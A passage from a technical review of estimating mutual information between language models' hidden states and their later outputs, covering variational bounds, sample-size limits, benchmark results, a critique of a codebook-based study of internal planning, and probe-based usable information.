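Neural networks can find patterns in high-dimensional data even when the samples don't cover the whole space. Variational estimators use this by defining a quantity that can't exceed the mutual information, then training a network to make it as large as possible. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) derives the main bounds of this kind from the Barber–Agakov bound.

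Let q(y | s) be any predictor of the outcome from the state. Adding and subtracting its log probability in the definition of mutual information gives

I(S; Y) = H(Y) + E[ln q(Y | S)] + E[D(p(· | S) ‖ q(· | S))],

where E is an average over real samples. A divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves the lower bound H(Y) + E[ln q(Y | S)]. This is the entropy of the outcome minus the predictor's loss, the same bound that Pimentel and colleagues used for grammar. It requires H(Y), which is easy to estimate when the outcome is one of four letters. When the outcome is a whole continuation, H(Y) is as hard to estimate as the mutual information itself.

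A particular form of predictor makes H(Y) cancel. Let q(y | s) = p(y) e^f(s,y) / Z(s), where the critic f is a function that scores how well a state and an outcome fit together, and Z(s) is the average of e^f(s,y) over outcomes drawn without regard to the state. Substituting this into the Barber–Agakov bound gives

I(S; Y) ≥ E[f(S, Y)] − E[ln Z(S)].

We still have to estimate ln Z(s) for each state. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so replacing E[ln Z(S)] with ln E[Z(S)] can only lower the bound. The result is the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

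I(S; Y) ≥ E_matched[f] − ln E_mismatched[e^f].

Matched pairs are real samples, while mismatched pairs combine the state from one sample with the outcome from another. The bound is tight when f is the log of the density ratio p(y | s)/p(y), up to a constant. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network as the critic and replaces both averages with averages over samples. Poole and colleagues point out that the result is then neither an upper nor a lower bound. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average, so the estimate tends to be too high.

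The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids that logarithm. Since ln z ≤ z/e for every positive z,

I(S; Y) ≥ E_matched[f] − E_mismatched[e^(f−1)].

Sample averages estimate both terms without bias. For a fixed critic, the estimate is therefore correct or too low on average, though any single estimate can be far too high.

InfoNCE, from van den Oord and colleagues, uses a batch of K samples. For each state, the critic scores the true outcome and the K − 1 outcomes that belong to the other states:

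I(S; Y) ≥ E[ln( e^f(sᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(sᵢ,yⱼ)) )].

Suppose that in a batch of four, e^f is 9 for the true outcome and 1 for each of the others. The average of all four is 3, so this state contributes log₂(9/3) = 1.58 bits. If e^f is a million for the true outcome, the average is about 250,000 and the contribution is almost exactly 2 bits. It can't exceed 2 bits, because the true outcome's own score is part of the average. InfoNCE therefore can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Detecting 20 bits would require a batch of more than a million, and about a trillion scores.

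Poole and colleagues also construct bounds intermediate between InfoNCE, which is stable but misses large amounts of information, and NWJ, which can detect large amounts but is unstable. These bounds use a setting α between 0 and 1 and raise the limit on the estimate to log(K/α), where K is the batch size. With K = 128 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 13.6 bits, but the estimates have higher variance.

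### Rare pairs and unstable estimates

Suppose a state determines exactly which of a million equally likely outcomes will follow. The mutual information is then ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The density ratio is a million for the outcome the state determines and zero for every other outcome. When states and outcomes are paired at random, the ratio averages 1, but that average comes entirely from the one pair in a million that happens to match.

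Even with a perfect critic, a batch of 128 mismatched pairs nearly always contains no pair that happens to fit. The sample average is then 0, and NWJ gives 14.8 nats, which is 1 nat too high. About one batch in 7,800 does contain a fitting pair, which raises the sample average to about 7,800 and lowers the estimate to about −7,800 nats. The estimates average out to the right answer, but only over more batches than anyone would run. MINE does worse on a batch without a fitting pair, because it takes the logarithm of the sample average, and the logarithm of zero isn't finite.

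Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that something like this happens in general. Let r be the true density ratio. Its average over mismatched pairs is 1, so its variance there is the average of r² minus 1. The average of r² over mismatched pairs equals the average of r over matched pairs, because r is the factor that converts one kind of average into the other. The average of r over matched pairs is in turn at least e^I, since the average of ln r over matched pairs is the mutual information, I. With n mismatched pairs, therefore,

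variance of the average of r ≥ (e^I − 1)/n.

The variance of NWJ with a perfect critic is at least this large, and the same holds for MINE as n becomes large. With n = 128, the minimum standard deviation is about 0.2 when the mutual information is 2 nats and about 13 when it is 10 nats. The variance of these estimators can therefore grow exponentially with the mutual information, and keeping it steady requires the number of pairs to grow in proportion to e^I. A less accurate critic can give a lower variance, but its bound is looser.

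Song and Ermon's remedy, an estimator called SMILE, keeps MINE's formula but clips e^f to the range from e^−τ to e^τ when averaging over mismatched pairs, so a single rare pair can no longer dominate the average. If τ is 1, the standard deviation of the average over 128 pairs is at most about 0.1, however large the mutual information is.

Clipping introduces a bias, so the estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. In the example with a million outcomes, τ = 5 raises every zero to e^−5, and the estimate settles at about 18.8 nats, which is 5 too high. With τ = 0, the average is always 1 and the estimate is exactly right, but only because the critic is perfect. If a critic's scores were all 3 nats too high, the average over mismatched pairs would normally cancel the error, but with τ = 0 the estimate would also be 3 nats too high. A small τ makes the estimates stable, but their accuracy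 then depends on the critic being well calibrated. A large τ brings back the variance.

Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021), in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that SMILE is unstable in general because it clips only the mismatched term. A critic trained directly on the clipped formula could raise its scores without limit once they had passed the clipping point, and the estimate would rise with them. Song and Ermon avoid this by training the critic separately to distinguish matched from mismatched pairs.

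### The ln N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no estimator can escape these problems if it must give a guarantee without assumptions about the data. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96.

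The proof compares two distributions that look the same in a sample. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. For a sample of size N, the proof starts with a distribution that has an enormous number of possible outcomes. It keeps the most likely ones, about N² of them up to a constant factor, and replaces all the rest with that many equally likely outcomes. The new distribution has only a few dozen times N² possible outcomes, so its entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant. In N samples from either distribution, the rare outcomes are unlikely to repeat, just as two people in a small group seldom share a birthday. The pattern of repeats is therefore almost the same for both. A procedure that doesn't overestimate the new distribution's entropy must return a small number for it, and therefore for the original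 too.

Suppose a language model's state carries 200 bits about a continuation of 1,000 tokens, which is only 0.2 bits per token. With a million samples, the most anyone could certify is 2 ln 1,000,000 + 5 = 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. To certify all 200 bits, or 138.6 nats, the number of samples N would have to satisfy ln N ≥ (138.6 − 5)/2 = 66.8, which means about 10²⁹ samples.

A related limit applies to estimators that compare samples from two distributions, as MINE does with matched and mismatched pairs. According to *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), a high-confidence lower bound on the divergence between the two distributions can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples from each. The paper that introduced MINE had claimed that the required sample size grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos trace this claim to a misapplied inequality.

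By the theorem, samples alone can't guarantee that a large estimate is correct, though it may be. Text that looks random may follow a rule that nobody has found, and its entropy would then be far lower than it appears. Certifying a high entropy would require proving that no such rule exists.

### Estimates without a guarantee

Entropy is much easier to bound from above, because any predictor's average loss is an upper bound, apart from sampling error. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one predictor of Y alone and another of Y given S, and subtracting the second loss from the first. In *L2M*, Chen and colleagues use the same method for their first estimate of the information shared by two parts of a text. When McAllester and Stratos tested estimators on artificial data with a true value of 106 nats and batches of 128, this difference of entropies gave 104 nats, MINE gave 35, and InfoNCE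 gave 4.85, which is ln 128. They tuned every estimator's settings using the true value, so these results are better than the estimators would achieve in practice.

On real text, the method gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information is zero. I find the shuffled result reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate for pairs that share information. The losses of the predictors with and without the state are both too high by unknown amounts, so their difference can be too large or too small. If the excess is larger for the predictor without the state, the method overestimates the mutual information.

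Other estimators compare distributions using diffusion models. In a diffusion model, noise is added to data in many small steps, and a network is trained to estimate the score, the direction in which the noisy data become more probable. MINDE does this for two distributions, one in which the variables occur together as in the real data and one in which they are independent. If the variables are independent in the real data, the two scores are equal at every noise level. Otherwise they differ, and a weighted sum of their squared differences over all noise levels estimates the mutual information. InfoBridge instead trains a network to learn the average direction of random paths between paired points, and its formula for mutual information is exact if the network learns those directions perfectly.

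Neither method averages e^f over mismatched pairs, so neither has InfoNCE's ceiling or MINE's exploding variance. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found that estimators of this type handled large true values better than the others but needed the most samples, and tended to overestimate when samples were few. They also have to learn the full distribution of the data, including details unrelated to the dependence. For hidden states with thousands of dimensions, those details could be most of what they have to learn. Their success at large values doesn't contradict the ln N limit, because the limit applies only to guaranteed bounds and these estimators offer no guarantee.

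### Making the problem smaller

The most reliable solution is to predict a simple outcome, such as the final answer, the rhyme word or which of eight ranges the length falls in, instead of the whole continuation. The length range has at most 3 bits of entropy, far below the ln N limit for any reasonable sample. With 10,000 samples, the plug-in estimate of its entropy is too low by only about 7/20,000 nats. The Barber–Agakov bound then needs only a trained predictor, and there is no need to reduce the dimensions of the hidden state.

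However, the result covers only the chosen outcome, so a small value doesn't show that the state contains little information about the rest of the continuation. The researcher also has to choose the summary without looking at the samples used for the estimate, because Paninski's guarantees for counting assume that the categories are fixed in advance. Someone who tries 50 summaries and reports the largest value will overstate the information.

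Language models offer another solution that most sources of data don't. A model gives the exact probability of any continuation after any prefix, as the product of its token probabilities, provided the calculation uses the same sampling settings as the generation. No critic is necessary. Poole and colleagues show that when these conditional probabilities are known, we can bound the mutual information from both sides. Draw K prefixes, x₁ to x_K, and sample one continuation, yᵢ, from each. For each continuation, compute

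log₂[ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / average over j of p(yᵢ | xⱼ) ].

The expected estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information if the average in the denominator includes the continuation's own prefix, and an upper bound if it leaves that prefix out.

The lower and upper bounds can be far apart. Suppose there are 1,024 prefixes, and each continuation has probability 10⁻²⁰ after its own prefix and 10⁻⁵⁰ after each of the others. The lower bound is then 10 bits, the maximum for 1,024 prefixes, and the upper bound is about 100 bits. A wide gap is probably normal for long continuations on different subjects.

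The gap disappears if the researcher treats the 1,024 prefixes as the entire population, with each equally likely. The average over all of them is then the true probability of the continuation, and only sampling error remains. With two prefixes, for instance, a continuation with probability 0.02 after its own prefix and 0.005 after the other contributes log₂(0.02/0.0125) = 0.68 bits. But the result can't exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and it applies only to those prefixes. If they cover many subjects, much of the result will reflect the subject of each prefix. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to score every continuation after every prefix, or about a million combinations.

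Because these probabilities depend on the whole prefix, the calculation measures the ceiling, not the usable information in one hidden state.

The remaining option is to assume that the outcome depends on only a few combinations of the state's dimensions, even though the state may have thousands of dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed then depends on the number of relevant combinations. In artificial data with two 500-dimensional variables, they obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Their method requires a critic flexible enough to find the relevant combinations and enough samples to resolve the dependence among them. To detect failures, they repeat the estimate on smaller subsets of the data. If the estimate changes systematically with subset size, they extrapolate to correct the bias or flag the result as unreliable.

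The assumption is plausible for an outcome such as a yes-or-no answer, because a few directions in the state may carry all the relevant information. It is less plausible for a long continuation, because the information that two parts of a text share appears to keep growing with their length.

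## Mutual information estimators tested on known answers and on language models

An estimate without a guarantee may still be close to the truth. Researchers measure how close by testing estimators on data whose true mutual information they know.

### Checks that need no true value

In 2019, Song and Ermon proposed three checks that every correct measure of mutual information passes, whatever the true value is. The estimate should be zero for independent variables. Processing the variables should never raise it, and attaching a processed copy to the original should leave it about the same. The estimate for two independent copies of a pair should be twice the estimate for one.

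On images, none of the tested estimators passed all three checks. Methods that model each distribution separately and subtract did badly when the true value was low, probably because they were then computing a small number from two large, imprecise ones. Methods that train a critic failed the doubling check when the true value was high. InfoNCE must fail it once the true value is high enough, because its estimate in bits cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the batch size. If one pair of images shares 5 bits, the estimate for two pairs should be 10, but with a batch of 128 it is at most 7.

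Passing every check would not show that an estimator is accurate either, because one that always returned half the true value would also pass. Song and Ermon point out that a constant factor is harmless if the goal is only to increase or decrease the information, but it matters to someone who wants to know how many bits a state holds.

### Different estimators for different data

Foresti and colleagues built a much larger set of tests with known answers. Some start from simple variables and pass each one through an invertible function, which changes the data but not the mutual information. Others start from pairs of labels with a known dependence and replace each label with a random image from that class. If each label is recognizable from its image, the two images have exactly the same mutual information as the two labels.

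With one to three dimensions per variable, nearest-neighbor methods such as KSG were more accurate than methods with trained critics, especially when mutual information was high, and required much less computation. The critic methods stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when mutual information was low. MINDE, the diffusion method, did best when the true value was very large, recovering about 100 of 128 nats from Gaussian data with 64 dimensions per variable and 100,000 samples.

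However, when Foresti and colleagues converted each Gaussian coordinate to a uniform one, the same method recovered only about 50 nats. The conversion is invertible, so the true value was still 128 nats. Half of the estimate had depended on the shape of each variable's individual distribution, which does not affect mutual information.

The image tests are closer to the problem of hidden states. The table gives the absolute error of four methods in nats.

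| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photos reduced to 16 numbers, paired by label | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Object photos reduced to 512 numbers, paired by label | 2.3 | too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | unstable |
| Raw images of digits, paired by label | 2.3 | too slow | 0.40 | too slow | 0.51 |
| Raw images of digits, paired by brightness | 5.0 | too slow | 2.30 | too slow | 0.93 |

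The estimates for the photos were so accurate because a trained image network had compressed the photos first. On the uncompressed photos, the critic-based methods failed completely. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data before estimating, even for neural methods that could in principle learn the compression. In the photo test, the shared information was the kind of object pictured, which image networks are good at preserving. The advice is harder to follow with a language model because nobody knows beforehand which details of the hidden states are relevant to the later text, and a compression that discards those details will make the estimate too low.

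Some errors come from the data and would remain even with a perfect method. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share about 6.6 nats of mutual information, and changing the correlation by one millionth changes that figure substantially. One millionth is roughly the precision of single-precision arithmetic, and Foresti and colleagues saw estimates level off near 6.6 nats.

Rare events cause a different problem. Suppose that two variables both take a default value 99% of the time, and agree on one of about a million other values (2²⁰) the remaining 1% of the time. They share 0.28 bits on average, but nearly all of it comes from the 1%, where each sample contributes about 27 bits. With 1,000 samples, the number of rare events varies enough to give the estimate a standard deviation of 0.08 bits, even when it is computed from the exact probabilities. A model that usually writes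 the expected ending and occasionally does something very specific would produce such data.

A newer approach is to train a network as the estimator. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to map a set of samples directly to a mutual information estimate, using 625,000 artificial data sets with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. On the families of distributions it had trained on, its mean squared error was between a tenth and a hundredth of KSG's. On new families it was about a fifth of KSG's, but the typical error was still almost 3, on test data with true values from 0 to 40, and the error did not shrink as the samples increased from under 100 to 500. The network also failed Song and Ermon's data processing and additivity checks.

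In a separate experiment, versions trained on low-dimensional data did poorly on data that had more dimensions and came from a distribution not used in training. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and an unknown distribution, so they would differ from the training data in both respects.

### A protocol that can report failure

Abdelaleem and colleagues developed a procedure that gives an error bar and can return no estimate. Their main test data begin with ten pairs of variables that share 4 bits in total. Fixed random networks then turn each side into 500 numbers, which hides the ten underlying dimensions.

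The procedure works with any critic-based estimator, and they usually begin with InfoNCE:

1. Train the critic and track its estimate on held-out data. The training estimate climbs past the true value without any visible sign, while the held-out estimate rises, peaks and collapses. Stop at the peak.
2. Report the training estimate from that moment, because the held-out one tends to be too low.
3. Repeat with critics that summarize each variable in more and more dimensions, until the estimate stops rising.
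4. Divide the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and make a separate estimate from each part.
5. Plot the estimates against γ, fit a straight line, and extend it to γ = 0, which stands for unlimited data. The intercept is the final estimate, and the fit gives its error bar.

If the plot curves, the estimates are still changing with sample size in a way that a straight line can't correct. Abdelaleem and colleagues check for this by fitting a quadratic. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, they drop the smallest subsets and try again. If only values of γ up to 5 remain, the procedure returns "estimation unreliable".

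With 256 samples of two 500-dimensional variables, it gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits, against a true value of 4. On the same kind of data, KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. Two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits, even with 16,384 samples. MINDE did well at 128 nats, but this test had less data and far more dimensions, and the variables shared very little information.

With 64 times as much data (16,384 samples), though, the protocol gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, and that range excludes the true value. The error bars evidently reflect the scatter between subsets better than they reflect the critic's bias.

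When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits of mutual information over 100 underlying dimensions instead of ten, they recovered only part of the information with roughly 100,000 samples. With 500 underlying dimensions, each pair carried 0.008 bits, and no critic's estimate came close to 4 bits. In a simplified Gaussian model, the number of samples needed to detect any information grows as the square of the number of underlying dimensions, divided by the information.

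Some estimators become inaccurate when the mutual information is large, even with ten dimensions. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE could not exceed its 7-bit limit, and SMILE's estimates became too high as the amount of data grew. A version of SMILE stayed accurate by adding noise to the critic's summaries and penalizing excess precision in them.

Some wrong estimates pass the curvature test. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied their procedure to a different estimator, f-DIME, with 256 samples, the fit met the criterion but gave 1.14 ± 0.15 bits instead of the correct 4. The fitted line ran visibly above the points from the smallest subsets, so they added a check for lopsided errors. On a benchmark with spiral-shaped data, the fit for a small critic also met the criterion but gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, while a larger critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05 and the true value was 1.02. The test detects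 estimates that change with sample size, so it can miss the error of a critic that is too simple for the data, which can be the same at every size. Repeating an estimate with a larger critic is therefore worthwhile even if the first estimate passes the test.

The protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits on real images of digits, where the shared label carries 3.32 bits. Each image had 784 pixels, about as many dimensions as a hidden state in a small language model. This makes the method a reasonable candidate for simple outcomes, such as which of ten answers a model will give.

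### Turning a model's states into codes

Counting avoids the critic but requires discrete categories. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) applied counting to lookahead. They trained transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two artificial tasks. In one, the model completes sentences from an invented grammar. In the other, it receives the edges of a graph in random order, such as "4 17, 1 23, 9 7", and has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Short paths have two intermediate nodes and long paths have four.

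For each prompt, they collected the hidden states at every position and every layer except the last, which is about 590,000 numbers on the short-path task. An encoder network reduced these states to one vector and replaced it with the nearest of 256 entries in a codebook. A decoder then approximated the original states from that entry alone. Training aimed to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, with extra terms to keep the entries distinct and in regular use. The prompt's code is the number of the chosen entry.

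A second network of the same kind assigned one of 64 codes to the final-layer state at each later position. That state determines the probabilities for the next token, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues treat it as the model's decision at that position. They computed the plug-in estimate from the pairs of prompt and decision codes. They prefer this to a probe because the encoder isn't trained to predict the outcome, so it can't learn a connection that the model lacks.

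The codes limit what the method can find. Information about one of 64 codes can't exceed 6 bits, however much the states share. The codes also can't share more information than the states they summarize, so a low value may mean only that the encoder discarded the shared information. The reconstructions suggest that it discarded a lot. On the short-path task, the typical error for the prompt was 0.75 times the size of the original states, which leaves more than half of their squared magnitude unexplained. On the grammar, the error was 0.47 times their size.

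### A validation that could hardly fail

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the method on two constructed variables, A and B. A takes one of 1,024 labels with equal probability. B equals A with probability p, and otherwise takes one of the other 1,023 labels at random. The true mutual information is 10 bits when p is 1 and 4 bits when p is 1/2. They assigned each label of A a set of real hidden states from a random ten-token prompt, and each label of B a real final-layer state. Then they trained the encoders on those states and counted codes as before.

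In harder versions, each label had 16 sets of states, taken from prompts that differed by one token or from prompts with nothing in common. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues scaled each curve to its own maximum before comparing the estimates with the true value. The estimates rose and fell with the true value in all versions and for all codebook sizes, and came closer to it as the codebook grew.

The agreement in order is weaker evidence than it seems. Lowering p is the same as replacing more of B's labels with random ones. This also replaces more of B's codes with random codes, which, by the data processing inequality, can only reduce the information between the codes. So any fixed encoding that preserves some of the dependence, even a poor one, will put the values in the right order.

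Suppose an encoder records only whether a label is in the first half of the list. At p = 1 the codes share 1 bit, while the labels share 10. At p = 1/2 the codes share 0.19 bits, while the labels share 4. The codes still rank the two cases correctly, but they lose at least nine tenths of the information. Scaling each curve to its maximum hides the size of this loss, but the curves still differ in shape, because the value at p = 1/2 is 19% of the value at p = 1 instead of 40%.

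The improvement with larger codebooks is more useful, since a poor encoding might not get the shape right. It supports comparisons between positions within one experiment, which is how Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they intend the numbers to be read, but not claims about how many bits a prompt's states hold.

### Grammar, paths and decoys

On the grammar task, the prompt's code shared the most information with the decision about the next token. Ten tokens later, the shared information had dropped to about a fifth as much. It declined just as fast in a larger model with 0.3 billion parameters. Training a model to predict several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly.

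On the path tasks, the information did not fade in this way. For short paths, the prompt's code held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backward from the goal.

They also tested whether the model's states contain information about a correct path that the model doesn't write. Each graph contains two correct paths and at least one decoy, which starts at node 1 but does not lead to a solution. For the prompts that the model solved, they divided the mutual information between the prompt's code and the unused correct path by the mutual information between the code and a decoy.

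| Task | Training | Alternative-to-decoy ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, but the ratio falls from 7.60 for short paths to 1.45 for long ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret this as awareness of alternatives that weakens as paths get longer. However, for short paths they gave each whole path one of 512 codes, while for long paths they measured the information about each node separately and took the average. The fall could come from this change of method as well as from the longer paths.

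The scaling also makes the tasks hard to compare. Each curve is a fraction of the largest value in its own experiment, so the curves show how quickly the information fades but not which model's states hold more of it. If the grammar curve peaked at 3 bits, a fifth of that peak would be 0.6 bits. A path curve that stayed at 0.5 bits would look much more persistent, even though it would be lower throughout.

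### Two formulas to avoid

The paper's appendix gives the bias of the plug-in estimate as negative and corrects for it by adding the same amount. But for independent variables the estimate can only be too high, as the two-coin example showed, so the usual correction must be subtracted. Adding it would double the error. One of the papers the appendix cites for the formula has "upward bias" in its title.

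The mistake probably had little effect on these results. With 256 and 64 codes, the bias is about 0.012 bits for a million samples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe their samples as very large compared with the number of codes. They mostly report the uncorrected estimate, and found nearly the same values with Paninski's estimator. An upward bias also can't explain the high ratios, because it adds a similar amount to the numerator and denominator, which pulls the ratio toward 1.

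A further experiment on ordinary web text measured how much information each block of 16 positions shares with the decision about the next token. The latest blocks and last layers shared the most. This is partly true by construction, since the latest block in the last layer includes the decision state itself. The experiment also measured how much information the first 15 positions of the latest block add to what the final position already provides.

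Let A be the first 15 positions, B the final one and Y the decision. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(A; Y | B) = I(A, B; Y) − I(B; Y).

The appendix subtracts I(A; Y) instead, which gives I(B; Y | A), the information the final position adds to the earlier ones, when the intended quantity is what the earlier positions add to the final one. If the whole block shares 1 bit with the decision, the first 15 positions share 0.7 bits, and the final position shares 0.9 bits, then the correct answer is 0.1 bits, but the printed formula gives 0.3 bits.

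The calculation also replaces I(A; Y) with an approximation based on the following token's decision, and treats the single code of a block as if it contained the codes of its parts. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues concluded from a value of about 0.3 on their normalized scale that most of the dependence comes from the final position. Their conclusion may well be true, but this value is not evidence for it.

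### Would the prompt alone score as well?

The main difficulty in interpreting this study is that the prompt contains the whole graph, so the model's states must contain both correct paths in some form. The experiment can only show which parts of that information remain after drastic compression.

The curve on the grammar task may decline because of the grammar rather than the model. An ideal predictor of the golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row, holds 0.252 bits about the next symbol and 0.044 bits about the one after. The information falls by more than four-fifths in one step, even though the predictor discards nothing useful. To show that a model encodes less about later tokens than it could, one would need to compare its curve with the maximum possible for each later token. That comparison should be feasible because the grammar's rules are known.

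The path results have a similar explanation. In the short-path graphs, the goal has two neighbors, both on correct paths. The starting node has at least four, because the two decoys also begin there. The other nodes have random labels from 3 to 28, so each label has log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of entropy. Checking only which labels appear next to the goal, "2", narrows the second intermediate node to two candidates, a gain of 3.7 bits. The same check on the start, "1", leaves at least four candidates for the first intermediate node, a gain of at most 2.7 bits. The second node therefore looks better known than the first, even without working backward from the goal.

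The same shallow reading can produce a high ratio of alternative to decoy. Suppose a code records only the goal's two neighbors. There are 325 possible pairs, only a few more than the 256 codes available. The code shares about 3.76 bits with the unused correct path, because one of the two neighbors is on it, and about 0.36 bits with a decoy, because it rules out two labels. The ratio is about 10, higher than any that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found, even though producing the code doesn't require tracing a path. They argue that trivial overlap can't explain their result, because the correct and decoy paths share only the start node. But that argument doesn't rule out a code that records only the goal's neighbors.

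Training a code to reconstruct the raw text should not make it favor the edges around the goal, so the ratios may still reflect something the model learned. But learning to emphasize the goal's neighbors requires much less of the model than encoding a second complete path as a backup, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two.

The choice of target adds to the uncertainty, because the final-layer state at a later position also draws on the prompt through attention. Its code can therefore share features with the prompt's code that never affect the output. In the larger grammar model, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained probes to predict the later tokens themselves from the prompt's states, but these were clearly better than chance only for the next token. The probes may have been poor because their input was enormous. Part of what the codes share may also concern the prompt more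 than the later tokens.

A direct test would run the same pipeline on the prompt's text and on the states of an untrained copy of the model, with the trained model's later outputs as the target in both cases. If the resulting codes predicted those outputs as well as the trained model's codes do, the persistence and the ratios would be properties of the task. If the trained model's codes did clearly better, training would have made its later outputs easier to recover from its states. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report no comparison with a code of the prompt's text, so their results show that a compressed summary of the model's states predicts its later decisions, but not how much of that prediction the model itself made possible.

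## What a probe's score measures and which baselines it needs

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed hidden states without regard to the outcome, so their codes could lose details that predicted it. A probe has the opposite weakness because it is trained on the outcome. It picks up whatever helps predict that outcome, including quirks of the training examples and clues that anyone could find by reading the text. Its score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other predictors.

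### From loss to bits

The outcome's entropy minus a probe's average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the state and the outcome (the Barber–Agakov bound). A lower loss brings this bound closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex.

A probe's loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of its average loss. The outcome's entropy minus the held-out loss is therefore, in expectation, a lower bound on the mutual information between the state and the outcome, although a single test set can by chance give a result above the true value. The plug-in estimate of the entropy is slightly too low on average, which makes the result more conservative.

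The training loss has no such property. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs, the size of GPT-J's hidden states, can almost always reproduce any set of yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 examples. If the labels are coin flips, the training loss can approach zero, and the estimate would then be close to 1 bit of information when the true value is zero. On new examples, the probe's confident guesses would be wrong half the time, and the bound would be far below zero.

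The same accuracy can go with very different amounts of information, so accuracy is not a bound on any quantity in bits. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy, and three probes each predict the answer correctly 90% of the time.

| Probe | Accuracy | Loss (bits) | Entropy minus loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident on every prompt | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
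| Certain, and always right, on half the prompts; 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, on the rest | 90% | 0.361 | 0.639 |
| 99.99% confident on every prompt | 90% | 1.329 | −0.329 |

The second probe recovers more information than the first because it separates the easy prompts from the hard ones. The third probe scores below zero because it is overconfident. Using a separate set of data to lower its confidence to 90% would raise its score to 0.531 bits.

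When one outcome is much more common than the other, accuracy can miss the state's information about the outcome altogether. Suppose the model answers "yes" 90% of the time. On half the prompts the state makes "yes" certain, and on the other half it makes "yes" 80% likely. The best guess is always "yes", so accuracy is 90% with or without the state, but the state carries 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits. Many recent studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC would be above chance in this example, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be converted into bits without more information.

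### How computation creates usable information

For a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, Xu and colleagues write usable information as

I_V(S → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | S),

where H_V(Y | S) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach with the state, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. Every family must let a predictor ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. Ordinary probes for discrete outcomes can also output any fixed set of probabilities, which makes H_V(Y) equal to H(Y). For these probes, usable information can't exceed mutual information, and a trained probe's entropy minus held-out loss is in expectation a lower bound on both.

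A network can create usable information. Suppose a model will answer "yes" if exactly one of two statements in the prompt is true, and each statement is independently true half the time. An early layer stores their truth values as two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1. The best linear probe gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 in all four cases, so it extracts zero bits. A later layer also stores the product ab. A linear probe can then extract the full bit, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". Both layers have 1 bit of mutual information with the answer, and a probe with its own hidden layer could have extracted that bit from the earlier layer.

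Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the family of predictors is simple enough, the estimate is close to the true value with high probability. Their error bound has one term for the family's flexibility and another for sampling. If no predictor gives an outcome a probability below 1%, the sampling term for 100,000 examples is about 0.11 bits at 95% confidence.

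### What the state adds to a reader of the text

For latent commitment, the relevant quantity is what the state adds to a particular reader of the text. Let B be what the reader provides, such as word counts or another model's predicted probabilities. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, write the conditional form as

I_V(S → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, S).

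Hewitt and colleagues estimate conditional usable information by comparing two probes. One receives the baseline B together with the state, and the other receives B with zeros in place of the state. The estimate is how much better the first probe predicts than the second.

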